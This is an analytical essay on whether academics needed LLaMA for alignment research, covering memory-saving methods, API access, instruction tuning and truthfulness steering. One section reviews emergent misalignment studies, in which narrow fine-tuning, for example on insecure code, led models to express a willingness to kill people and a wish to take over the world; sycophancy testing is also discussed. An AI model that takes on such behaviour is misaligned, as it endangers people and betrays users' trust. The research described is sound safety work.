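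Fine-tuning GPT-J was no harder than fine-tuning LLaMA-7B. Taori and colleagues trained Alpaca in three hours on eight 80 GB GPUs, and reported that this cost less than $100 on most cloud providers. GPT-J needs slightly less memory, so a group that could afford to train Alpaca could also have fine-tuned GPT-J. Even RLHF would have been possible on that machine. With GPT-J as the policy, reference model and reward model, PPO needs 96 + 12 + 12 = 120 GB, plus memory for activations and a value function, and the eight GPUs have 640 GB in total.

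LLaMA did increase the performance a researcher could get from one GPU. Meta AI stressed that LLaMA-13B can run on a single GPU while beating GPT-3 on most benchmarks. In 2022, a researcher who wanted an open model of roughly GPT-3's standard needed OPT-175B, which takes up 350 GB. Hardware limits therefore explain fairly well why researchers who needed a model this capable would have waited for LLaMA, but not why someone whose study worked on GPT-J would have done so.

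### Ways to use less memory

Researchers had several ways to reduce these requirements, and most of them predate LLaMA. Microsoft researchers published low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in June 2021. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they have only 65,536 entries to train, or 0.4% as many. ROME also adds a low-rank matrix to W, but computes it from a formula, whereas LoRA learns it by ordinary training. Because W never changes, the computer does not have to store gradients or Adam's averages for it. The Microsoft group reported that this cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. For GPT-J, the same approach cuts the requirement from 96 GB to little more than the 12 GB of weights,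 plus activations.

LoRA still requires enough memory to hold the model's weights. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each number less precisely. In the simplest 8-bit version, a program scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127 and rounds the rest to whole numbers. The list 0.5, −1.2, 3.0 becomes 21, −51, 127, and scaling back gives 0.50, −1.20, 3.00, which is almost exact. But if the list also contains 60, the first three numbers become 1, −3 and 6, and scaling back gives 0.47, −1.42 and 2.83. Large transformers have a few activations that are much larger than the others, so this kind of rounding can ruin their output.

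In August 2022 a group led by Tim Dettmers at the University of Washington published a method that processes these few large values at 16 bits and everything else at 8 bits. It halves the memory needed for BLOOM's weights to 176 GB, which fits on eight 24 GB consumer cards. Two months later, researchers in Austria and Switzerland compressed OPT-175B to about 3 bits per weight, or 66 GB, small enough to run on a single 80 GB card.

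People could also run BLOOM together using Petals, which came out of the BigScience project in September 2022 and splits the model between volunteers' computers over the internet. Each of BLOOM's 70 layers takes about 2.5 GB at 8 bits, so a 24 GB card can hold eight or nine. A researcher's own computer sends activations to the first volunteer's computer, which runs some layers and passes the result on. Unlike a typical commercial API, Petals gives researchers the activations between layers, and they can train small added weights of their own.

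Petals generated around one token per second. Meta's toxicity test on OPT-175B required 5 million tokens (10,000 prompts × 25 continuations × 20 tokens). Generating these one at a time would take Petals about 58 days, so it was more useful for studying a few examples closely than for large evaluations.

QLoRA (May 2023), also from Dettmers and colleagues, is the only one of these methods that came after LLaMA. It stores the frozen weights at 4 bits and trains LoRA matrices on top of them. This shrinks LLaMA-65B's weights from 130 GB to 33 GB, and researchers could fine-tune the model on one 48 GB card. QLoRA reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning in 2023, but not only for Meta's models. It also shrinks GPT-NeoX-20B's weights to 10 GB.

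### API access as a substitute

Academics without the hardware could pay OpenAI to run GPT-3 for them. By November 2021 they no longer needed OpenAI's approval to use the API, according to Shevlane. OpenAI also gave some academics free use, and someone at the company told him that more than 15 universities were taking part. One research group became the API's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and OpenAI told it that its experiments were costing too much. By Shevlane's count, the API was available in 152 countries in March 2022, but not in China or Russia.

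Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, to find out how much safety research an API could support. They started with safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, had published since 2020, and added relevant papers that cited them. The table shows how the researchers got access to the models they studied. "Internal" means they or their organisation had built the model.

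| Papers | Internal | API | Open model | More than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By academics | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| By AI companies and labs | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| On alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| On evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| On interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| On robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bucknall and Trager collected the papers in the first week of April 2023, about six weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. The ten academic papers on open models must therefore have relied almost entirely on earlier models, which is good evidence against the claim that academics couldn't do safety research before LLaMA. But those models may not have been GPT-2, GPT-J or related models, and the counts don't show how many of the eight alignment papers came from universities. The sample also leaves out academic work that cited none of the original papers, so it can't show how much research universities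 were doing overall.

Bucknall and Trager class 19 papers as alignment, a category that includes work on reducing toxicity or increasing honesty and helpfulness. None of these papers used an API, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning a model. Many alignment methods also require control over the training loss. For example, researchers can't apply RLHF's KL penalty or the DPO loss through an API that only accepts examples for fine-tuning.

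APIs worked best for evaluation, since researchers mostly needed to send prompts and read the answers. Even so, a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that it was expensive to collect enough outputs for statistically significant results. Researchers also often didn't know what they were testing. One author published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, and later learned it hadn't. Wei and colleagues decided against comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 to measure the effect of instruction tuning, because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base model.

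The interviews provide the best evidence that limited access held academics back. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that the availability of models often decided which projects they took on. One could not study how models respond to fine-tuning because the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Another wanted to study behaviours that small models did not show. This researcher described the models that the group could easily run on its own hardware as "completely inadequate", and the best downloadable ones as "maybe borderline viable" on rented machines.

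The researchers had enough memory to run some open models, but not any that were good enough for these projects. Interpretability researchers were less affected, because their methods were not yet practical for the largest models and many worked on toy networks with only a few attention heads.

LLaMA did not immediately end the complaints either. One interviewee contrasted ChatGPT and GPT-4 with EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, which struggled to keep track of what x and y stood for after they were defined. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this interview probably took place after LLaMA's release.

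Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build research APIs with more flexible fine-tuning, token probabilities, better information about each model, and continued access to old versions. OpenAI gave a few academics access to GPT-4 fine-tuning in 2023, but Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still called on companies to provide stable model versions and a structured programme for researchers.

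## Weak base models and missing instruction tuning

Licences and memory don't explain why academics would have preferred LLaMA-7B to GPT-J, but GPT-J had two other weaknesses that people often treat as one: it contained little knowledge, and it did not follow instructions. Stanford's Alpaca addressed both at once, with new instruction data and a new base model, so we can't tell from it which weakness had held research back. In the first half of 2023, other groups varied the data and the base model separately, and their results roughly indicate how much each contributed.

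### Training tokens and exam scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with questions from elementary to professional level. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The table compares base models whose prompts included five answered examples before each question.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU score | Share known |
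|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 180B | 24.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300B | 26.2% | 2% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 402B | not tested | – |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 472B | 33.6% | 11% |
| OPT-30B | 180B | 26.1% | 1% |
| BLOOM (176B) | 366B | not tested | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000B | 35.1% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 1,000B | 46.9% | 29% |
| LLaMA-33B | 1,400B | 57.8% | 44% |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,400B | 63.4% | 51% |

The last column corrects for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

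score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

The scores for OPT-6.7B and Pythia come from Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and the others come from Touvron and colleagues. Neither group tested GPT-J or BLOOM. Pythia-6.9B is the best available stand-in for GPT-J, since EleutherAI trained both on the Pile and they are similar in size. If GPT-J performed about as well, its scores would be close to chance. The token count for GPT-J comes from EleutherAI's model description, *GPT-J 6B*. The count for GPT-NeoX-20B is calculated from Black and colleagues' training run of 150,000 steps, with about 3.15 million tokens per step.

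LLaMA-7B scored only 1.5 points higher than GPT-NeoX-20B on this test. LLaMA-13B was clearly better and also beat GPT-3's 43.9%. So LLaMA-7B, the base model that the Stanford group used for Alpaca, was hardly better on this test than a model anyone could have downloaded a year earlier, though it needed only a third of the memory.

Longer training accounts for much of this. Touvron and colleagues at Meta started from research by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had shown that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a smaller model trained on more text often beats a larger one trained on less. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. That advice minimises the compute used in training, which happens once, but a larger model also needs more compute every time someone uses it. Meta therefore trained its small models for much longer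 than recommended, and found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, LLaMA-7B took 4.0 × 10²² operations and GPT-NeoX-20B took 5.7 × 10²². LLaMA-7B scored slightly better with about 30% less compute because Meta trained a smaller model on more text.

But Meta also removed duplicate lines, filtered out low-quality pages and changed the architecture, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the extra tokens in the figures above. Wang and colleagues say only that the extra tokens are the likely reason for LLaMA's advantage.

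Small differences in the table mean little because the test conditions varied. Wang and colleagues measured 33.8% for LLaMA-7B with five examples, while Meta reported 35.1%. With no examples, Wang and colleagues measured 31.5%. Meta copied the OPT-30B score from another paper.

### Research that needs knowledge or obedience

Researchers used GPT-2 or GPT-J to trace circuits, edit facts and extract memorised text, none of which requires a model that can pass exams. Refusal, honesty and sycophancy are harder to study with such weak models.

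A refusal is informative only if the model understood the request and could have complied. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J to write a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. It produced an imaginary discussion in which one speaker says, "You should never try to write a love letter to a dead person." GPT-J was only continuing the text, as base models do, but a careless researcher might count this as a refusal.

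A model lies in answer to a question only if it represents the truth in some form and outputs something else. When OPT-30B gets an MMLU question wrong, it's almost certainly because it doesn't know the answer, so its errors can't be used to measure its honesty.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A simple test is to ask a model a question, ask it again with a note that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model's answer changes. This measures sycophancy only on questions the model can answer correctly without guessing. Out of 1,000 MMLU questions, there would be about 510 of these for LLaMA-65B, 115 for GPT-NeoX-20B and 15 for OPT-30B. OPT-30B's answers might still change often, but mostly from one guess to another.

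Researchers could have worked around the models' lack of knowledge by choosing easier questions. Hase and colleagues found 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, and a sycophancy test could have used facts like those. However, GPT-J would also have had to respond to the prompt as a question from a user with an opinion, and a base model may instead continue it like the opening of a forum thread. The earlier models' lack of knowledge therefore made this research awkward, and their lack of instruction tuning made the results hard to interpret.

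### How the Stanford group made Alpaca

Taori and colleagues named two things that a university group needed to build an instruction-following model cheaply: a strong base model and good instruction data. They took LLaMA-7B as the base model and got the data from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, using a simplified version of a method called self-instruct:

1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for the self-instruct project.
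2. They showed text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and prompted it to write more instructions.
3. They collected 52,000 different instructions with text-davinci-003's answers, which cost less than $500.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the pairs, which brought the total cost to less than $600.

The training in the last step is ordinary next-token prediction, with one change that Wang and colleagues describe for their own models. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

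L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33. The instruction is part of the input, but its tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to answer instructions instead of writing more of them.

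Instruction tuning is simpler than RLHF, but it does little to correct the base model's factual errors. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, the instruction-tuned model Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

In a blind comparison on a range of everyday requests, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With 179 comparisons, chance alone could shift Alpaca's share by about seven percentage points in either direction. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and said its scale and diversity might be limited.

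A larger test produced a much worse result. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained LLaMA-7B on the same 52,000 examples and tested it on 805 instructions. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to text-davinci-003's only 21.4% of the time. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the difference between 50% and 21% is too large to ignore, so Alpaca was probably further behind text-davinci-003 than the students' comparison suggested.

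### The instruction-tuned models of 2022

Before Alpaca, researchers could already download several models that followed instructions. By the end of 2022, these included T0 and BLOOMZ from BigScience, Flan-T5 from Google and OPT-IML from Meta. Some did well on exams. In the comparison by Touvron and colleagues, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 55.1% on MMLU, well above LLaMA-13B and close to LLaMA-33B. It could also run on one consumer graphics card.

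*OPT-IML* (2022) reports large improvements over OPT at both 30 and 175 billion parameters. At the smaller size, instruction tuning raised the MMLU score from 26.1% to 43.2%, about the same as GPT-3's. *OPT-IML* also reports that its tuned models did worse on MMLU than models Google had tuned under similar settings.

These models are strong evidence that academics did not have to wait for LLaMA to get a knowledgeable open model that followed instructions. A researcher could have run the sycophancy test above on Flan-T5 in late 2022. Its score of 55.1% implies that it knew the answers to about 400 of every 1,000 questions, so the test could have measured how often it abandoned an answer it knew.

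As assistants, however, they had serious shortcomings, mainly because of their training data. Their developers had added instructions to existing language-processing datasets, such as collections of exam questions or reviews to classify. The right answer to such a task is often a word or a sentence, but an assistant also has to write letters, explain things at length and decline some requests.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of data by tuning the same base model, LLaMA-7B, on several datasets. The table shows some of the results. The preference column gives the share of 805 comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the model's output above that of text-davinci-003. The toxicity column gives the share of toxic replies to prompts designed to elicit hate speech.

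| Tuning data | Source of the answers | Mean answer length (tokens) | MMLU, no examples | Preferred | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.5% | not tested | 85.4% |
| Flan V2 | existing datasets | 31 | 45.4% | 3.1% | 77.5% |
| Self-instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 35.6% | 4.0% | 89.0% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 41.6% | 21.4% | 63.2% |
| Open Assistant | people | 213 | 33.0% | 51.4% | 39.2% |
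| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 42.2% | 57.3% | 3.9% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 44.5% | 62.4% | 5.5% |

Flan V2 is the kind of data used to train Flan-T5. The model trained on Flan V2 had the best exam score in the table but was the worst assistant, and the training did little to stop it from writing hate speech. This evidence is indirect because Flan-T5 has a different base model, but it suggests that researchers who wanted to study refusals in 2022 would have found few in these models.

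Longer answers get higher preference scores. Among the 13B models that Wang and colleagues trained, the correlation between GPT-4's preferences and the number of different tokens in an answer was 0.96. Some of the gap between Flan V2 and ShareGPT is therefore due to longer answers, which aren't necessarily better. The toxicity scores come from a separate classifier and show a similar difference, so length can't be the whole explanation.

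GPT4-Alpaca provides the cleanest comparison. It was trained on the same 52,000 instructions as Alpaca, but with answers from GPT-4 instead of text-davinci-003. This change raised the preference score from 21.4% to 57.3% and cut toxic replies from 63.2% to 3.9%. GPT-4 judged the preferences and may favour answers that resemble its own, but it did not judge the toxicity.

The quality of the model writing the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and good models arrived late. An academic group could have generated data with GPT-3 before 2022, but the self-instruct row shows that the result would have been poor even with LLaMA as the base model. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 the following March. Good instruction data became cheap at almost the same time as LLaMA appeared, for reasons unrelated to Meta. People could also write such data themselves,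 as Open Assistant's volunteers did, but producing their roughly 35,000 examples would have been a large undertaking for a single university group.

### Dolly and GPT-J

Days after the Alpaca announcement, the software company Databricks trained GPT-J on the same data and called the result Dolly. Conover and colleagues did the training in 30 minutes on one machine. Dolly was company research, but it comes close to testing whether older base models were too weak, because it kept Alpaca's data and replaced LLaMA-7B with a model from 2021.

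The change in behaviour was obvious. Asked for the love letter to Poe, Dolly wrote one, addressed to "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe" and signed "Sincerely, [Your Name]". Asked for a camera advertisement, untuned GPT-J had produced an account of buying a camera and wondering whether the offer was a scam, while Dolly produced a usable advertisement. In his blog post *24th March 2023*, Willison (2023) described the original GPT-J as "extremely difficult to interact with" and thought the tuned version felt much more like ChatGPT.

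Dolly's answers were worse than their fluency suggests. Its love letter contains the line "the moment I saw you, I never wanted to see you again", and its list of five science-fiction books includes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. Databricks later said that Dolly made factual errors and did poorly on mathematics, dates and complicated prompts, among other things. It also said that it had not designed Dolly to compete with more modern models.

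Conover and colleagues suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from instruction data rather than larger or better base models. They based this on before-and-after examples, reported no benchmark scores, and did not compare Dolly with Alpaca. Databricks also sells tools to companies that want to train their own models, so it had a commercial interest in showing that an old, free model was good enough.

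Databricks' next model provides some support for the importance of data. It had 12 billion parameters and was tuned on a different set of instructions. *dolly-v2-12b*, the company's description of the model, reports that it did worse than the original Dolly on some benchmarks, despite being larger. Databricks attributed this to the content and size of the tuning data, but said that the explanation needed further study.

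Dolly shows that GPT-J could learn to respond to instructions, and that the training was within a university's means. *Dolly Replication*, a model posted on Hugging Face, was trained the same way in six hours on a workstation with two graphics cards. The method would have worked equally well before February 2023 if someone had had the data. Dolly alone does not show how much worse a tuned GPT-J was than a tuned LLaMA.

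### The same data on OPT, Pythia and LLaMA

Wang and colleagues answered that question for two closely related models. They tuned OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B on the same mixture of seven datasets, including Flan V2, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT. The table shows each model's scores before and after tuning.

| Test | OPT-6.7B | Pythia-6.9B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples | 25.0 → 32.6 | 25.8 → 34.8 | 31.5 → 44.8 |
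| School mathematics, with written reasoning | 3.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 16.0 | 10.0 → 25.0 |
| Programming, at least one success in ten attempts | 0.9 → 8.9 | 13.7 → 20.9 | 20.5 → 29.1 |
| Preferred to text-davinci-003 | 25.9 after | 23.5 after | 48.6 after |
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 83.3 → 53.6 | 82.7 → 56.9 | 85.4 → 10.6 |

These figures allow a rough division of the credit. Untuned OPT scored 25.0% on MMLU and tuned LLaMA scored 44.8%, a difference of 19.8 points. A researcher could cross that gap in either order:

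- **Change the base model, then tune it.** Replacing OPT with LLaMA adds 6.5 points, and tuning adds 13.3. The base model accounts for 33% of the difference.
- **Tune OPT, then change the base model.** Tuning adds 7.6 points, and replacing OPT with LLaMA adds 12.2. The base model accounts for 62%.

The two answers differ because LLaMA gained more than OPT from the same data. No single share is correct, but about half for each is a fair summary. The base model accounts for 30% to 53% when the comparison starts from Pythia, and for 32% to 52% in school mathematics when it starts from OPT.

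In programming, LLaMA's better base accounts for about 70% of the difference from OPT, but only about half of the difference from Pythia. Untuned OPT could barely program, so the larger share reflects a particular weakness of OPT more than a general advance between 2022 and 2023.

The same calculation is impossible for the preference scores because Wang and colleagues did not test the untuned models, which they said had little ability to follow instructions. After tuning, LLaMA beat the other two by more than 20 points, but tuning LLaMA on different data moved its score much more, from 3.1% to 62.4%. Tuned OPT and Pythia also scored slightly higher than LLaMA did with Alpaca's data, though the difference is small enough that GPT-4's bias toward long answers could explain it. By this measure, an older base model tuned on the best data of mid-2023 was about as good an assistant as the model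 that is supposed to have opened the field.

The last row matters most for research on refusals. The same examples cut LLaMA's toxic replies by 75 points, OPT's by 30 and Pythia's by 26. OPT tuned in this way would still have complied with more than half of the hateful prompts. Researchers could have studied why it was so inconsistent, but it would have been a poor stand-in for a commercial assistant.

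However, a better base model does not always learn to refuse more reliably. Llama 2 7B beat LLaMA-7B on every capability test in the comparison, but after the same tuning it still gave toxic replies 39.9% of the time. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Tuning also mattered less as models got larger. The mixture raised LLaMA's zero-example MMLU score by 13.3 points at 7B but only 0.5 at 65B. The untuned 65B model already scored 58.7% and, according to Touvron and colleagues, could follow basic instructions. LLaMA's largest version therefore partly solved both problems without tuning, although most academics could not have afforded to fine-tune it in February 2023.

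### Style and knowledge in copies of ChatGPT

Human judges may not notice when a model has learned an assistant's style but not its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) demonstrated this with GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, all at UC Berkeley, collected public conversations with ChatGPT into a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix and fine-tuned the models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

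About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Adding more conversations soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them.

Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different impression. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

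| Tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad set of conversations made both models less accurate, although people liked their answers better. Gudibande and colleagues generated the data for the last row specifically to resemble the test, so that row shows that copying one narrow skill is much easier than copying a whole assistant.

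The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for a copy trained on 150 million tokens. GPT-4 judged 98% of the copy's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57%. In one example, the copy gave a confident, well-organised but completely wrong explanation of the difference between two machine-learning algorithms.

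Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. This is almost the opposite of Databricks' conclusion, but Databricks looked at whether a model responded to the request, while Gudibande and colleagues checked whether the response was true.

Their results also appear to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found large gains on MMLU after tuning. The choice of data explains much of the conflict. Tuning on ShareGPT conversations alone raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score, measured with five examples in the prompt, from 46.4% to 47.7%. Tuning on the full mixture, which contained exam-style tasks, raised it to 51.9%. Gudibande and colleagues believe that fine-tuning generally helps a model use knowledge it already has. Tuning on exam-style tasks probably does this, which would also explain why LLaMA gained more than OPT did.

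Their comparison is weaker evidence of how GPT-J or OPT would have performed, because GPT-2 XL was the only earlier model they tested and it was much smaller than either LLaMA model. They used size as a stand-in for quality, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of longer training.

Imitating ChatGPT also limited the copies' use in alignment research. They became less toxic with more imitation data because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Academics had white-box access to the copies, which ChatGPT did not allow, so they could study how LLaMA represented a refusal. But OpenAI had decided what ChatGPT refused and had not published the data or training behind it, so academics could not study how the original training had produced the refusals. As Gudibande and colleagues point out, some scientific questions are hard to answer with a model whose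 training depends on a closed one.

### Emergent misalignment in small models

Later research on emergent misalignment provides another way to compare the importance of size and training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, after which it generated text expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

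Later in 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reported emergent misalignment in modern models with about half a billion parameters, a third of the size of GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't require a very large assistant model. Fully fine-tuning a model of this size takes about 8 GB of memory plus activations, which many universities had in 2019.

If half a billion parameters are enough to show this failure, the earlier models were not too small, and the important difference must lie in training. Developers now train small models on far more text and usually also tune them to be assistants. The finding alone doesn't show which change matters, and GPT-J might show the same failure if someone gave it Dolly's tuning first.

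Size may still affect how easily the failure appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, so they could subtract any damage from ordinary fine-tuning. They then had each copy complete 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each, and repeated the experiment with a second random seed.

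Only the two assistant models above 200 billion parameters became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed, and seven showed no effect. Across the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the training data differed. Turner and colleagues got their results by training small models on data such as bad medical advice rather than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data. Even with medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible.

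They also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after they controlled for size. That makes sense if the failure is partly a loss of earlier alignment training, which an untuned GPT-J never had. But the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 also showed the effect with one of the two seeds, so instruction tuning may not be necessary. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide further evidence that pre-training matters. They could use a model's activations before the harmful training to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, and this worked with both base and instruction-tuned models.

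The phenomenon may be less robust than the first reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. A related effect, in which a little good data seemed to restore a misaligned model very quickly, largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. We can therefore reasonably conclude that parameter count did not rule out this kind of research before 2023, but not that every small model with modern training will reliably show the failure.

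## Alignment studies that used LLaMA-class models in 2023

Within eight months of LLaMA's release, university groups had used it or models fine-tuned from it to study truthfulness, human feedback and harmful answers. GPT-J could have supported much of this work, though probably with weaker results. Most of the experiments that GPT-J could not have supported as released needed a model that follows instructions, and academics usually chose Stanford's Alpaca.

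### Shifting LLaMA's activations towards true answers

Earlier work, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), had suggested that a model's activations can contain a correct answer even when its output is wrong. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to use this to make LLaMA-7B more truthful without training it further. All five researchers worked at Harvard University. Their method has four steps:

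1. **Collect activations.** They paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs. LLaMA-7B read each pair, and they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. **Probe the heads.** For each of the 1,024 heads, they trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. Many classifiers did no better than guessing. The best, on a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.
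3. **Choose a direction.** They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each one, they averaged the activations for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction from the false average to the true one.
4. **Shift the activations.** While LLaMA generated an answer, they moved the output of each chosen head in that direction at every token.

If x is a head's output, θ the direction and s the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, the shifted output is

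x′ = x + α · s · θ

Li and colleagues chose α = 15 after trying several values. If s is 0.1, the method adds 1.5 along the direction, which is far outside the head's normal range, but it intervenes on fewer than 5% of the heads.

The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B and two models fine-tuned from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The first column of figures is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment.

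| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

"Inference-Time Intervention" (2023) shifted the activations of LLaMA-family models as they generated answers, to make those answers more truthful. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, this doubled Alpaca's combined score for truth and informativeness. Vicuna gave far more true answers, but the share of informative ones, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score, fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger shifts made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often.

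These gains call for caution because two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, and a human check found that they slightly overrated truthfulness. The multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on those judges, rose by only three to six points. A much simpler method that needs only API access also did better on LLaMA-7B. When Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions as examples in the prompt, the combined score reached 49.5, compared with 43.5 for the shift based on the same number of questions. Using both gave 51.4.

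Li and colleagues found the directions with TruthfulQA, but the shift also improved LLaMA-7B's results on other tests. Its score rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on the MMLU exam questions and from 46.6% to 51.3% on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions. They also tried a direction found by CCS, which doesn't use labels. It raised the combined TruthfulQA score only to 33.4, compared with 31.2 for a random direction, which suggests that labelled examples helped a great deal.

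Li and colleagues could have run their LLaMA-7B experiment on GPT-J. They write that the idea applies to "any GPT-style system" whose activations researchers can read and change. TruthfulQA and GPT-J both date from 2021, and a probe trained on labelled data in the CCS study had worked fairly well on GPT-J. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 project by Turner and colleagues that steered GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its activations, so this general kind of experiment did not depend on LLaMA.

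The Alpaca result is harder to attribute. The combined score rose by 32.6 points for Alpaca and 11.8 for LLaMA-7B, although the two scored about the same before the shift. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model much easier to steer. Someone could have tuned GPT-J the same way, as Databricks did with Dolly, but nobody knows whether the shift would then have raised its score as much.

### Simulated raters in AlpacaFarm

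Academics who wanted to compare methods of learning from human feedback had to pay people to judge model outputs each time they changed something. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) replaced these people with language models. Eight of the nine researchers were at Stanford, and the other was at the University of Toronto.

AlpacaFarm prompted OpenAI's models to choose the better of two answers, and combined different models and prompts into 13 simulated raters. To imitate people's inconsistency, it also reversed a quarter of the choices at random when producing training data. Simulated comparisons cost $6 per thousand, so the 10,000 in its training set would cost $60, compared with the $3,000 paid to crowdworkers.

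AlpacaFarm evaluated models with the same simulated raters, but without randomly reversing any of their judgments. These raters cost $12 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. They agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Since agreement among people was low, matching it is not a demanding standard.

Simulated and human feedback can agree on single answers but still produce different rankings of training methods. To check for this, Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems with each kind of feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the 11 were existing models, such as GPT-4, that they had evaluated but not trained. Without these, the correlation was 0.94, which is still high but rests on only a few methods.

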